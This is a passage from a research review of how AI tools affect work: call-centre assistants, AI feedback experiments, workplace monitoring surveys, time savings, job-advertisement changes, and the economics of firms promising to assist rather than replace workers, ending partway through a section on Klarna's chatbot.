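*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines newer software, an assistant that transcribed calls as they happened, filled in forms and labelled customers' emotions. The researchers spent a week at a Chinese electricity company's call centre and interviewed 13 agents. Three of the co-authors work for a power-grid company.

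The agents valued the transcript most. They could check an address without asking for it again, and one agent whose headset failed continued the call by reading the customer's words on the screen. But the software transcribed strong accents and Cantonese poorly. It also split up phone numbers, so agents had to type them in by hand, and it sometimes stopped transcribing 10 or 15 minutes into a half-hour call.

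The assistant's form-filling often added work for agents. It drafted a long summary where the company wanted one or two sentences in its own standard terms, and one agent said she could sometimes have typed the summary faster herself. It also predicted which local unit supplied the customer's electricity, and agents had to check the prediction because an error could send the job to the wrong place.

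Most agents ignored the emotion labels. One said that the software based its labels only on volume and mistook normal speech for a bad attitude. An agent can safely ignore a wrong label on a customer because she can hear the customer herself, but she couldn't ignore a wrong label on her own voice if it lowered her monthly score. Qin and colleagues did not study whether managers used the transcripts to evaluate agents, but errors in the transcripts would affect any score based on them.

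### Better feedback, less trust

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment that tested whether AI gives workers better feedback than managers do. A large Asian financial company selected 265 new employees who phoned borrowers about overdue payments. For a month, each received a daily email about mistakes in the previous day's calls. Half, chosen at random, got these emails from an AI system, and the other half got them from experienced managers.

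The AI transcribed recorded calls, compared the employee's words with examples of good practice, and suggested better wording for each mistake, such as giving vague information or insulting the borrower. Both the AI and the managers checked five of the roughly 100 calls each employee made a day. The journal received the paper in July 2020, so the system predates today's language models.

The company also chose at random what to tell employees about who had written the emails, whether or not it was true. This let the researchers separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of believing it came from a machine. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

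| | Employees believed a manager wrote the feedback | Employees believed AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A manager wrote it | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI wrote it | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Employees collected 12.9% more when the feedback came from AI rather than managers, but 5.4% less when they believed it came from AI. A company that used AI feedback and told employees so would therefore have collected about 7% more than one that used feedback from managers and told employees so.

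The AI pointed out about 24 mistakes on average in its feedback emails, while managers pointed out about 11 in theirs. By the fourth week, employees who received AI feedback had stopped making about 18 of their early mistakes if they thought a manager had written it, and about 14 if they knew it came from AI. In a survey, employees who believed the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

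Whether AI or a manager wrote the feedback, together with a few personal details such as age, accounts for about 85% of the variation in how much employees improved. That share is unusually high. One would expect luck to matter more in debt collection, since some borrowers have no money or don't answer the phone. Repeating the experiment at another company would therefore be valuable.

The trial also tested AI feedback under favourable conditions. The feedback was meant for training, and the managers who gave it had no say in promotions or dismissals. Everyone's calls were monitored, so the experiment can't show how monitored work differs from unmonitored work. Tong and colleagues measured the money collected and employees' views of the feedback, so their results leave open whether the job became more stressful or gave employees less freedom. Nobody left during the month, but a month is too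 short to learn much about quitting.

Tong and colleagues recommend that companies explain the AI system's purpose and limits to employees rather than hide their use of AI. They say employees have a right to know that software is monitoring them. They also suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to beginners, because the loss from disclosure was smaller among people who had been at the company longer. But all the employees were still on probation, and the longest-serving had been there for seven months, so the experiment provides little evidence about veterans.

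### How common monitoring is

The European Commission's AIM-WORK survey covered 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes digital monitoring, which collects data about workers, from algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job.

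| Digital monitoring | Share of workers | Algorithmic management | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37% | Software allocates shifts | 24% |
| Entry, exit or movement | 36% | Software allocates tasks | 21% |
| Internet use | 14% | Software awards points or prizes | 13% |
| Activity on camera | 14% | Software ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Calls or emails | 12% | Software gives instructions | 10% |
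| Keystrokes, screen or documents | 11% | Software sets the pace | 5% |

Workers could report only the monitoring they knew about, so the true figures may be higher. About half said their employer had explicitly told them about it. In a 2024 US survey described by Equitable Growth (2026), 69% of workers reported some electronic monitoring and 37% reported monitoring of their productivity, but the questions differed from the European ones.

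Much algorithmic management involves no AI. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) points out that many systems follow fixed rules, and that managers in ordinary workplaces usually have more control over the software than those on ride-hailing or delivery platforms. A program that assigns shifts in rotation counts as algorithmic management but is very different from software that rates an agent's empathy.

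On average, monitoring was only weakly linked to job quality. Workers who reported more kinds of monitoring had slightly less autonomy (a correlation of −0.07) and slightly more stress (0.04). Differences in monitoring could account for only about 0.5% of the variation in autonomy.

Combinations of practices mattered more than individual ones. About 2% of workers experienced all the main types of monitoring and algorithmic management at once, and their working conditions were clearly worse. Conditions were also clearly worse for the 7% who had their location tracked and received automated directions, mostly in industries such as transport and mining. But Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant harm for the 9% whose computer activity was monitored and whose performance was rated automatically.

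That last result seems to contradict the call-centre studies, because this group's monitoring most resembles call scoring. However, this kind of monitoring was most common in finance and insurance, where many employees have more freedom than call-centre agents. Call centres scored above average for automated task allocation, pace-setting and ranking, but only 69 respondents worked in them. The survey suggests that office monitoring is not usually harmful, but it does not show whether monitoring harms agents whose every call is scored.

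The survey also gives no sign that using AI at work leads to more monitoring. People who used AI as well as computers and mobile devices reported 1.44 kinds of monitoring on average, the same as people who used those devices without AI. But the survey mainly covered chatbots that workers chose to use. Employers have far more opportunity to monitor workers when they build an assistant into their phone system.

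### Coaching, fairness and safety

One argument for monitoring is that it helps employers coach their workers. The debt-collection experiment supports this, at least for new employees doing a structured task. Workers elsewhere can get that benefit only if their employers use the data to teach them, and most of the American workers in the 2017 survey thought theirs did not.

Monitoring could also make evaluations fairer. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 calls a month and makes a serious mistake in 1% of them, or 20 calls. A supervisor who listens to 40 calls will miss all 20 in about two months out of three. If the supervisor hears one, the agent will look worse than an equally careful colleague whose mistakes the supervisor missed. Software that checks all 2,000 calls removes most of this luck.

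Checking more calls doesn't remove bias. If the software wrongly flags 1% of every agent's good calls, each agent gets about 20 false alarms, and the ranking stays roughly fair. But if it misrecognises one agent's accent and wrongly flags 3% of her good calls, she gets about 59, and a larger sample only makes this false result look more certain. Salaam reports complaints from workers of colour that such tools are biased when they rate empathy, and from workers whose pronunciation the software doesn't recognise. These are a union's accounts rather than measured error rates, but the Chinese agents also found that speech recognition failed on strong accents.

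A complete record can also help a manager who wants to get rid of someone. O'Brady told Isaacs that when a manager complained about a bad call, the union used to be able to point to the agent's good statistics over the past year. Now the manager can search AI-made transcripts for every error the agent has made. In the example above, he would find 20 serious mistakes by a competent agent. He would find as many by each of her equally careful colleagues, but he has no reason to search their calls. To judge her fairly, an arbitrator would need to see the colleagues' records too. One union contract forbids managers from searching calls by keyword.

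Safety is a stronger reason for tracking lorries than for scoring call-centre workers' voices. In the AIM-WORK survey, 60% of heavy-truck and lorry drivers said their employer tracked their vehicle. Tracking could help to enforce rest breaks or find a driver after an accident, but the published comparisons cover stress, autonomy and working hours, not accidents, so they can't show whether it makes drivers safer. In call centres, monitoring could even add to physical harm if it speeds up the work. In the 2017 survey, 43% of the workers had suffered a repetitive stress injury.

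## Worker surveys and job advertisements

A call centre or a software firm can change in ways that most workplaces don't. Surveys of thousands of workers can measure how common a change is, although they depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Job advertisements provide the employer's view, because they list the tasks and skills a firm wants from new recruits.

### Where the saved time goes

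For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37% had done so in the previous week. For each of their main tasks, these recent users reported how AI had changed the time spent and the amount produced, and whether the task gave them a sense of achievement.

On average, recent users said AI had cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half reported saving almost nothing, while a small group reported saving more than 20%. Merola and colleagues cite other surveys with similar average savings, about 3% in Denmark and 5.4% in the United States.

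The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour a week. Suh and Oh conclude that workers spent the time they saved mainly on leisure. But half an hour is about a third of the hour and a half they saved, so some of the time is unaccounted for. Workers may have gone home earlier, or their survey answers may be inconsistent.

People who saved more time did not report a larger rise in output (the correlation was 0.008). They may have rested instead of producing more, but errors in their answers would also push the correlation towards zero. It is hard for people to estimate how much they would have produced without AI, and 36% of users said their output had fallen. Errors of a few percentage points could account for the whole average time saving, and developers in the 2025 trial of AI coding tools made far larger errors.

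AI seemed to reduce rest at the American technology company where employees sent prompts during lunch, but the Korean average suggests the opposite. Both results can be right, because a national average is weak evidence about firms where people supervise several coding agents at once.

The share of time that Korean users spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Suh and Oh report these results by occupation and give no overall figure for the workforce. About 70% of a typical user's time saving came from a single task, so the effect on her job depends heavily on whether she finds that task fulfilling. For example, a user might spend 20 hours a week on fulfilling work and 20 on other work. If AI saves her an hour and a half of the fulfilling work and she rests during that time, the fulfilling share of her work falls from 50% to 48%, even though she does no more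 of the other work than before.

Users who saved more time were more satisfied, even when their output had changed by the same amount. The link is weak. A time saving of 3.8% went with a rise in satisfaction of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to +5.

### New tasks at the same pay

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, which let Humlum and Vestergaard check some of what workers reported.

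Eighty-five percent of the chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% mentioned extra breaks or leisure. This seems to contradict the Korean result, but the Danish percentages are shares of people, not of hours. They also add up to more than 100%, so someone who mostly rested and did a little extra work could have reported both. People may be more willing to report other work than a longer break.

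Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% where employers did not. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that AI use followed ethical and legal rules. Another quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on its use. Even among teachers who had never used chatbots, 10% reported extra work, mostly from dealing with students' use of AI.

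Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the gap did not widen afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's records changed and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours over the next two years, so the time savings had not noticeably raised pay or shortened the recorded working week. These records can miss unpaid evening work and changes of pace during the day, so they don't show whether work intensified.

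Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's launch, especially to IT support. Chatbots may help people enter unfamiliar work, or newcomers may have more reason to use them.

### Encouragement, tools and training

About 43% of the Danish workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use, and 6% had employers who banned it. Where employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided a company chatbot or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one for work and 28% did so daily.

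The table compares what users reported at different workplaces, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and experience. The first column of figures gives the share of users reporting each outcome where employers did none of the three. The other columns give the difference from that share in percentage points. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

| Users reported | None of the three | Encouragement alone | Company chatbot alone | Training alone | All three |
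|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time saved | 70% | +8.7 | 0 | −6.5 | +12.2 |
| More than an hour saved per day of use | 15% | +3.4 | −2.4 | −0.6 | +3.7 |
| Better quality | 46% | +7.6 | −3.3 | −4.1 | +16.1 |
| More creativity | 45% | +6.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 | +10.8 |
| Entirely new tasks | 8% | +3.9 | +2.7 | +7.8 | +10.0 |

Workers whose employers encouraged AI use reported more benefits of every kind, but those who received only training reported fewer. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that employers who only train their staff often want to prevent misuse, since compliance tasks were especially common among trained workers. The three employer measures together were also associated with more benefits than their separate differences would suggest. For quality, those differences add up to almost nothing, but users with all three measures were 16 points ahead.

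Humlum and Vestergaard treat these links as descriptive because employers chose what to offer. Observable firm characteristics, such as age and productivity, explain little about which firms encouraged chatbots, but the researchers had no measure of how good the managers were. The users also differ between workplaces. Encouragement probably brings in people who expected to gain little from a chatbot, which would make its benefits look smaller than they are. But workers whose managers praise AI may feel they should report a benefit. The survey also does not show whether workers felt free to refuse the tool.

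### Cause and selection across Europe

Workers who use AI may report more changes in their tasks because AI changed those tasks, or because people in fast-changing jobs are more likely to take up AI. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, tried to separate the two explanations with a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used AI at work. Users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. The questions covered all technology, so task changes caused by a new payroll system, for example, would also count.

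Henseke's method relies on differences in AI use between countries. About a quarter of workers used AI in Luxembourg, but fewer than 3% did in Bosnia and Herzegovina. If AI changes tasks, they should change more in highly exposed occupations, such as IT professionals, than in less exposed ones, and this gap should be wider in Luxembourg. Henseke predicted AI use in each occupation from its exposure and from AI use in the rest of the country, an approach economists call a shift-share design. A person who adopts AI because her own job is changing has little influence on either predictor.

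Henseke applied this method to 344 combinations of country and broad occupation, counting only people who used a computer at work, and detected no effect. The estimate for new tasks is very imprecise. It implies that if AI use rose by 10 percentage points, the share of workers reporting new tasks would rise by 1 point, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4. If AI had caused the whole difference between users and non-users, one would expect a rise of 1 point. The estimate for removed tasks is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the difference between users and non-users, which suggests that much of that difference came from selection.

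The method could still give a wrong result if some other change, such as remote work, affected exposed jobs most in the countries that used AI most. Most of the interviews also took place in the first half of 2024. The result fits the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, in which researchers detected no change in people's mix of tasks. Danish users did report new tasks, but they had to judge for themselves whether chatbots were the cause.

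Selection also complicates the evidence on autonomy. Among European employees in occupations equally exposed to AI, those with more say in their organisation's decisions were more likely to use it. A survey that finds more autonomy among AI users may therefore reflect who adopts AI rather than its effect on their jobs.

Henseke also cites a Danish employee survey by Holm and Lorenz (2022), conducted before generative AI. In high-skilled occupations, AI was associated with higher skill. Where AI gave workers instructions rather than information, it was associated with less autonomy and a more tightly controlled pace of work. Call-centre software that tells agents how to speak is an example of this use. The same caution applies to this study, because employers may choose such systems for jobs they already control closely, so the software may not have caused all of the difference.

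### The tasks people would rather keep

Workers most want AI to take over the tasks they find pointless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey of American workers as Ranjit and colleagues. Workers rated how pointless each task was, for example by saying whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, their desire to hand it to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks. The same worker could see different parts of a job differently. For example, one nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful.

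The tasks workers want to hand over differ from the tasks AI could do. Ranjit and colleagues linked tasks exposed to AI to happiness, freedom and creativity, but the link to creativity is less secure because it did not hold when they used only ratings from real workers. Their main analysis also used ratings of thousands of further tasks from a language model playing the part of workers. The differences are also small, since they counted gaps of as little as 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

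Exposure helps to predict who uses AI, but it does not measure use. In Henseke's 2024 data, about 25% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations used AI, compared with 1.5% in the least exposed fifth. Workers who do use AI may use it for only some of their tasks. A designer, for example, may come up with every layout herself and use AI only to resize the images.

The exposure results cast doubt on the idea that AI will take over only the drudgery, but they don't show whether people enjoy a task less when AI helps with it. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same workers about the same tasks before and after they started using AI. The Korean survey comes closer to this than the exposure studies because it covers actual use, but it relies on people's memory of how they worked before.

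### Rewritten job advertisements

If firms are redesigning jobs around AI, they should be asking recruits to do different tasks. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) looked for this change in a database of more than 188 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They sampled 9.4 million, using one language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and a second to assess whether generative AI could at least halve the time each task took without lowering its quality. They used these assessments to give each advertisement an exposure score between 0 and 1. The average score peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered.

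The average can fall because firms advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they list less exposed tasks for the same kind of job. The researchers separated the two:

change in average exposure = effect of the new mix of jobs + effect of new tasks within jobs + interaction

Suppose half of all advertisements are for writers, whose exposure is 0.8, and half are for cooks, whose exposure is 0.2. The average exposure is 0.5. Later, writers make up only 40% of advertisements, and their exposure has fallen to 0.7, so the average is 0.4. The new mix alone would have lowered the average by 0.06, and the new tasks alone by 0.05. The interaction adds back 0.01, because the fall in writers' exposure now applies to fewer advertisements.

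From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in the mix of jobs advertised accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure since 2021, and new tasks within jobs accounted for 39.5%. The share due to the mix was largest for senior jobs, at 71%. For junior jobs, firms changed both which jobs they advertised and what those jobs involved.

AI may not be the main cause of the fall in average exposure, which began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that exposed jobs are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as finance, and that advertisements for these jobs started to fall around the time American rates rose. They also compared advertisements within the same occupation, industry and seniority level, but not within the same firm. If banks that want analysts to write reports stop hiring while other banks continue, the average advertisement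 for an analyst changes even if no bank has rewritten its own.

Lower exposure doesn't mean lower skill either. An advertisement that no longer mentions drafting reports might ask for difficult negotiations instead, or for filing.

Wang and colleagues also cite Harvard research by Chen and co-authors (2025) on skill requirements. Demand for workers fell and skill requirements became simpler in occupations where AI is likely to automate tasks, while demand rose and requirements became more complex where AI is likely to augment workers. This suggests that some jobs are coming to need less skill and others more, much as happened when computers changed the work of inventory clerks and accounting clerks.

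Job advertisements don't always describe the work accurately. A recruiter may copy an old description, leave out dull chores or ask for more skills than the job needs. Some employers may now use AI to write advertisements, which could change the wording without changing the job. Advertisements also describe jobs for new recruits, so they don't show changes in the work of existing staff.

### Freelancers who correct AI's work

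Clients can change freelancers' work faster than employers can redesign jobs, because each contract is separate. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients increasingly produce routine text and code with AI and then hire freelancers to correct it, for less than they once paid for original work. A writer who mostly corrects AI text gets less practice at writing. The job may also come to be seen as one that almost anyone can do, so both kinds of deskilling would occur together. Rajpal expects AI to take over the correcting too, leaving freelancers without their old craft or a new one.

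This position paper is mostly argument. Its claim that clients now pay for correction comes from interviews with freelancers in an unfinished study. Rajpal doesn't report how many of them have switched from producing work to checking it, or any test of their skills.

The evidence that demand has fallen is firmer. Rajpal cites studies that found less demand for freelance coding, writing and image-making after tools such as ChatGPT spread, and lower earnings for freelancers in exposed occupations. One of these studies found that experienced, highly rated freelancers fared no better than others, but Merola and colleagues cite a study in which demand fell for less experienced freelancers in exposed work. These findings show that freelancers lost work, but they do not show that the work they kept had turned into checking.

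Rajpal's best precedent is translation. As machine translation improved, many translators moved from translating texts to correcting machine drafts, usually at a lower rate. Yet correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than writing a new translation. Translators at least have professional associations that publish guidance on rates, which most online freelancers lack.

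## Whether a firm can commit to assisting workers instead of replacing them

An employee is usually harder to replace than a freelancer, partly because she knows things about the firm's customers and systems that nobody has written down. A firm that wants a good AI tool needs her to share this knowledge and to use the tool openly, so that the developers can see which suggestions she accepts, which she corrects and what she does when the tool fails. Both help improve the tool, which makes it easier for the firm to manage without her or to hire someone cheaper. If she foresees this, she has a reason to keep her knowledge to herself and to hide how she uses the tool.

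The firm may sincerely intend to keep the worker, but its interests will change once it has the better tool. She therefore has to judge its promise by what it will want then. The promise is a credible commitment only if keeping it will still be in the firm's interest, or if breaking it would hurt the firm or is prohibited.

### A bargain over two years

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, analyse this problem in a model with one firm, several workers and two periods. Contracts can't solve it because the firm cannot observe how much each worker knows, so it cannot tie her pay to sharing all of it. A first-period contract also does not bind anyone on jobs or wages in the second period. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) makes a similar point about experts who train beginners. Nobody can verify how much tacit knowledge has been passed on,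 so any contract for it is incomplete.

In the model, AI can harm a worker who keeps her job. It increases what the firm could produce without her, which weakens her position when they next negotiate her pay.

In a simplified example, a worker who shares everything she knows produces 100 a year. She and the firm split equally whatever the firm could not have produced without her, so without AI each gets 50. If the firm trains an AI system on her first year's work and the system can then produce 40 alone, only 60 is left to split in the second year. She gets 30 and the firm gets 70, although she does the same work as before. If she holds back in the first year, output falls to 80, but the AI system can later produce only 10 without her. She then gets 40 in the first year and, if she shares everything in the second, 45 that year, for a total of 85 instead of 80.

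| Over two years | Worker gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| She shares everything and the firm trains no AI | 100 | 100 |
| She shares everything and the firm trains AI | 80 | 120 |
| She expects the firm to train AI and holds back | 85 | 95 |

Holding back is better for her than sharing, but it leaves both sides worse off than if the firm had trained no AI. The firm would therefore gain if it could bind itself not to train AI on her work. If it only promises not to, it can wait until she has shared everything, then train the AI and collect 120. Cullen and colleagues find that a binding commitment would benefit both sides under some conditions.

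The example leaves out any output that AI adds while she stays. If the tool also made her more productive, a promise never to build the tool would waste that gain, and both sides could do better with a binding promise to share the gain.

### The unpaid contribution of top performers

The best workers have the most expertise to give away when AI is trained on their work. Cullen and colleagues report that AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its top performers so that a customer-service model can copy how they solve problems and talk to customers. The maker of the GPT-3 tool for support agents gave top agents' chats extra weight in training, and those agents gained almost nothing from the tool.

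Suppose ten top agents each resolve three problems an hour, and a tool trained on their chats helps 100 newer colleagues each resolve 0.3 more. The firm gains 30 resolutions an hour from the tool, as many as the ten agents produce themselves, but it pays those agents only for the chats they handle. American law generally gives employees no rights over the data their work generates, so the firm owes them nothing for the additional 30 unless a contract requires payment. If bonuses depend on how agents rank against each other, the top agents could lose money as their colleagues catch up.

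### Whether workers hold back

Many workers do not yet know that records of their work can train AI. In early 2025 Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 employed Americans. Over 80% said they had know-how that their employer had not documented, such as how to deal with clients. Participants chosen at random watched a two-minute video explaining that AI can learn from records of people's work, and the others watched a similar video about what AI can do. The explanation raised an index of unwillingness to share know-how by 35%.

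These were only stated intentions, so the researchers also tested a decision with money at stake. Many participants earned extra income from online surveys, and an AI system that answered surveys would compete with them. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a March 2026 version of the paper with 971 participants. It reports that 41% of those who saw the explanation refused a $10 bonus for letting their past answers train AI, compared with 25% of the others. In the September 2025 draft, a similar question without the bonus produced a difference of only about 3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

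*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are less willing to share their know-how with AI systems than with other people. In the study, 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources handled a simulated problem from their own field, such as a customer demanding a discount. They then decided whether a company could store their solution, reasoning and conversations for reuse. When other professionals would reuse the material, 30 of 31 agreed. When AI systems would reuse it, 23 of 30 agreed, and participants in that group worried more about being replaced and losing control.

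Most people still shared, but they were not risking their own jobs. Real employees may also be less able to refuse. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 90% of American firms that collected data on their workers gave them no way to opt out. Workers may then hold back in less visible ways, such as leaving a client's habits out of the shared notes. About 60% of the workers in the 2025 survey had work-related information in the history of a personal AI account.

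Workers may also share freely because they don't expect AI to eliminate jobs. Merola and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years. Employees surveyed at the same time expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. If the executives are right, workers may share less as they find out.

### When keeping the promise pays

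A firm that needs its workers' help year after year has more to lose than the firm in the two-year example. Game theorists call this a repeated game. If workers stop cooperating for good once the firm breaks its promise, the firm will keep it when

L × d/(1−d) ≥ G

G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, and L is the yearly loss of cooperation, starting the year after. The discount factor, d, is what a payment of 1 next year is worth to the firm today. Since d/(1−d) equals d + d² + d³ + …, the left-hand side is the present value of all future losses.

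With d = 0.9, the fraction d/(1 − d) equals 9. If G is 30 and L is 5, the future losses are worth 45, which is more than G, so the firm keeps its promise. If L is only 3, the losses are worth 27 and the firm does better by breaking the promise.

The promise therefore weakens as the firm needs less new know-how. A shop whose products change every month will keep needing its staff to tell the tool what customers ask, but an office whose procedures rarely change may need little more know-how from its staff once the tool has learned them. Meanwhile, G probably rises as the tool improves.

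Suppose L is 5 but everyone knows that the firm will stop needing new know-how at some date. The losses add up to 30 only if that date is at least eleven years away. If it were exactly eleven years away, the firm would break its promise a year later, when only ten years remained. Workers who foresaw this would hold back from the start.

The condition also depends on how likely the firm is to remain under the same management long enough to suffer the losses. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new owner takes over and the old promise no longer matters to anyone, d effectively falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The present value of losing 5 a year is then only about 21, which is too little to make the firm keep its promise.

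Workers must also notice that the firm has broken its promise, which is difficult if it just stops filling the jobs of people who leave. They must also be able to withhold their know-how. Where software records every call and keystroke, the firm gets much of that know-how whether workers cooperate or not, so L is small. Monitoring can therefore make a promise of assistance less believable even if the firm never uses the data to discipline anyone.

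Other losses may increase L. Armstrong and Shah found that firms provoked resistance when they aimed AI at tasks workers enjoyed. Murray's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance* reports Armstrong and Shah's view that people use AI more effectively when they feel their employer is investing in their growth.

### Pressure to imitate and to keep up

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate work and too little to augment workers. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation ultimately creates far more value, because it makes new products and services possible. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's answers can pass for a person's. A machine that imitates people well can also replace them, and workers then lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever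 controls the technology. In the repeated game, this loss of bargaining power would make L smaller.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have not tested it enough. It questions Brynjolfsson's example of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as someone who augmented the bookshop instead of automating it. A bookseller who lost her job to Amazon would hardly have noticed the difference. The objection is weaker if augmentation means that the worker keeps her job, but that definition leaves open whether the job gets better.

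Competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that keeps its promise may lose customers to rivals that cut costs by replacing staff. A firm that might go out of business also has less reason to care about cooperation ten years from now. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the return they promised. The survey covered AI projects of all kinds, so it does not show how often attempts to replace workers fail.

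Competition for workers, however, gives firms a reason to replace fewer of them. In the model in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025), only workers know which tasks they prefer. A firm that wants to attract them or avoid burnout may have to give some of them a better mix of tasks, which can limit how far it displaces them. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) finds in another model that a firm may do best to leave some of its AI capacity unused, because replacing one member of a team changes the incentives of the rest.

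### Automation that saves little, and automation that saves a lot

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technology "so-so" when it replaces workers but hardly raises productivity. When a machine cuts costs sharply, prices can fall and output can grow, so firms need more people for the work that machines can't do. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces creates little of this extra demand for workers.

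A firm may choose a machine that replaces a worker because it counts her whole wage as a saving. Suppose she earns $50,000 a year and could immediately find other work that pays $40,000 and produces $40,000 of value. The firm would count a saving of $50,000, but her new work would add only $40,000 of value elsewhere.

| Per year | AI costs $10,000 | AI costs $45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm saves | $40,000 | $5,000 |
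| Worker loses | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Combined result | $30,000 gain | $5,000 loss |

With the expensive AI, the firm gains less than the worker loses. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call for more technology that makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A firm that compares only its own costs has no reason to count that benefit to workers.

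Replacement is efficient with the cheap AI because the firm could pay the worker $10,000 a year to make up her loss and still be $30,000 ahead. A promise to keep her in the old job would waste that $30,000. On this view, society should let firms replace people and directly help those who lose their jobs. Some savings do seem large. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that firms replaced some outsourced tasks with AI services at a small fraction of the cost, though the effects varied between firms and emerged gradually.

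Direct help, such as severance pay, could also solve part of the commitment problem. Workers who are sure of compensation if they are dismissed have less reason to withhold their know-how. Severance pay is easier to write into a contract than payment for sharing know-how, because a court can check whether a firm has dismissed a worker but not whether the worker has shared everything she knows.

The argument is much weaker if nobody pays the compensation. It is also weaker if she spends a year out of work, which would cost her $50,000, more than the firm saves in that year. Money also does not replace the skill, freedom or sense of purpose she may have had in her old job. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* blames an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation, and asks why people contest the automation of white-collar work when they often accept it for blue-collar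 work.

### Jobs that are costly to split

A firm does not need to commit to assisting workers if replacing them would be unprofitable anyway. This is true of some jobs that Garicano and colleagues call strong bundles, in which the tasks are hard to separate. According to notes on a talk from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, tasks can be hard to separate because people have to coordinate them closely, because doing one provides knowledge for another, or because an employer can measure only their joint result.

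An account manager might negotiate prices with a client and also handle the client's complaints. She learns from the complaints how much the client would pay to avoid another late delivery. If AI took over the complaints, the firm would save some of her time but might negotiate worse contracts. Worse contracts would reduce G, so even a small loss of cooperation may be enough to deter the firm from breaking its word.

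Gans argues that automation tends to split a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and can widen it when operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context. If AI gets better at recording context, a job that is hard to split today may become easier to split.

A strong bundle may also protect only the senior worker. Gans finds that keeping a top job intact can eliminate a less expert one. For example, if a lawyer uses AI for research that an assistant used to do, her job grows while the assistant's disappears, yet the firm could truthfully say that it had assisted its lawyers.

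### Klarna's promise to share the gains

Journalists are more likely to report on dramatic job cuts and embarrassing reversals than on firms that keep their word. Company cases can therefore show how a promise works or fails, but not how often.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer-service chatbot in early 2024 and said it did the work of 700 full-time agents. That December its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had stopped hiring a year earlier. Its workforce had fallen by 22% to 3,500, mostly because people had left, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). He said he had won employees over by promising them part of the gains from AI through faster pay rises, but this promise did not cover the number of jobs.

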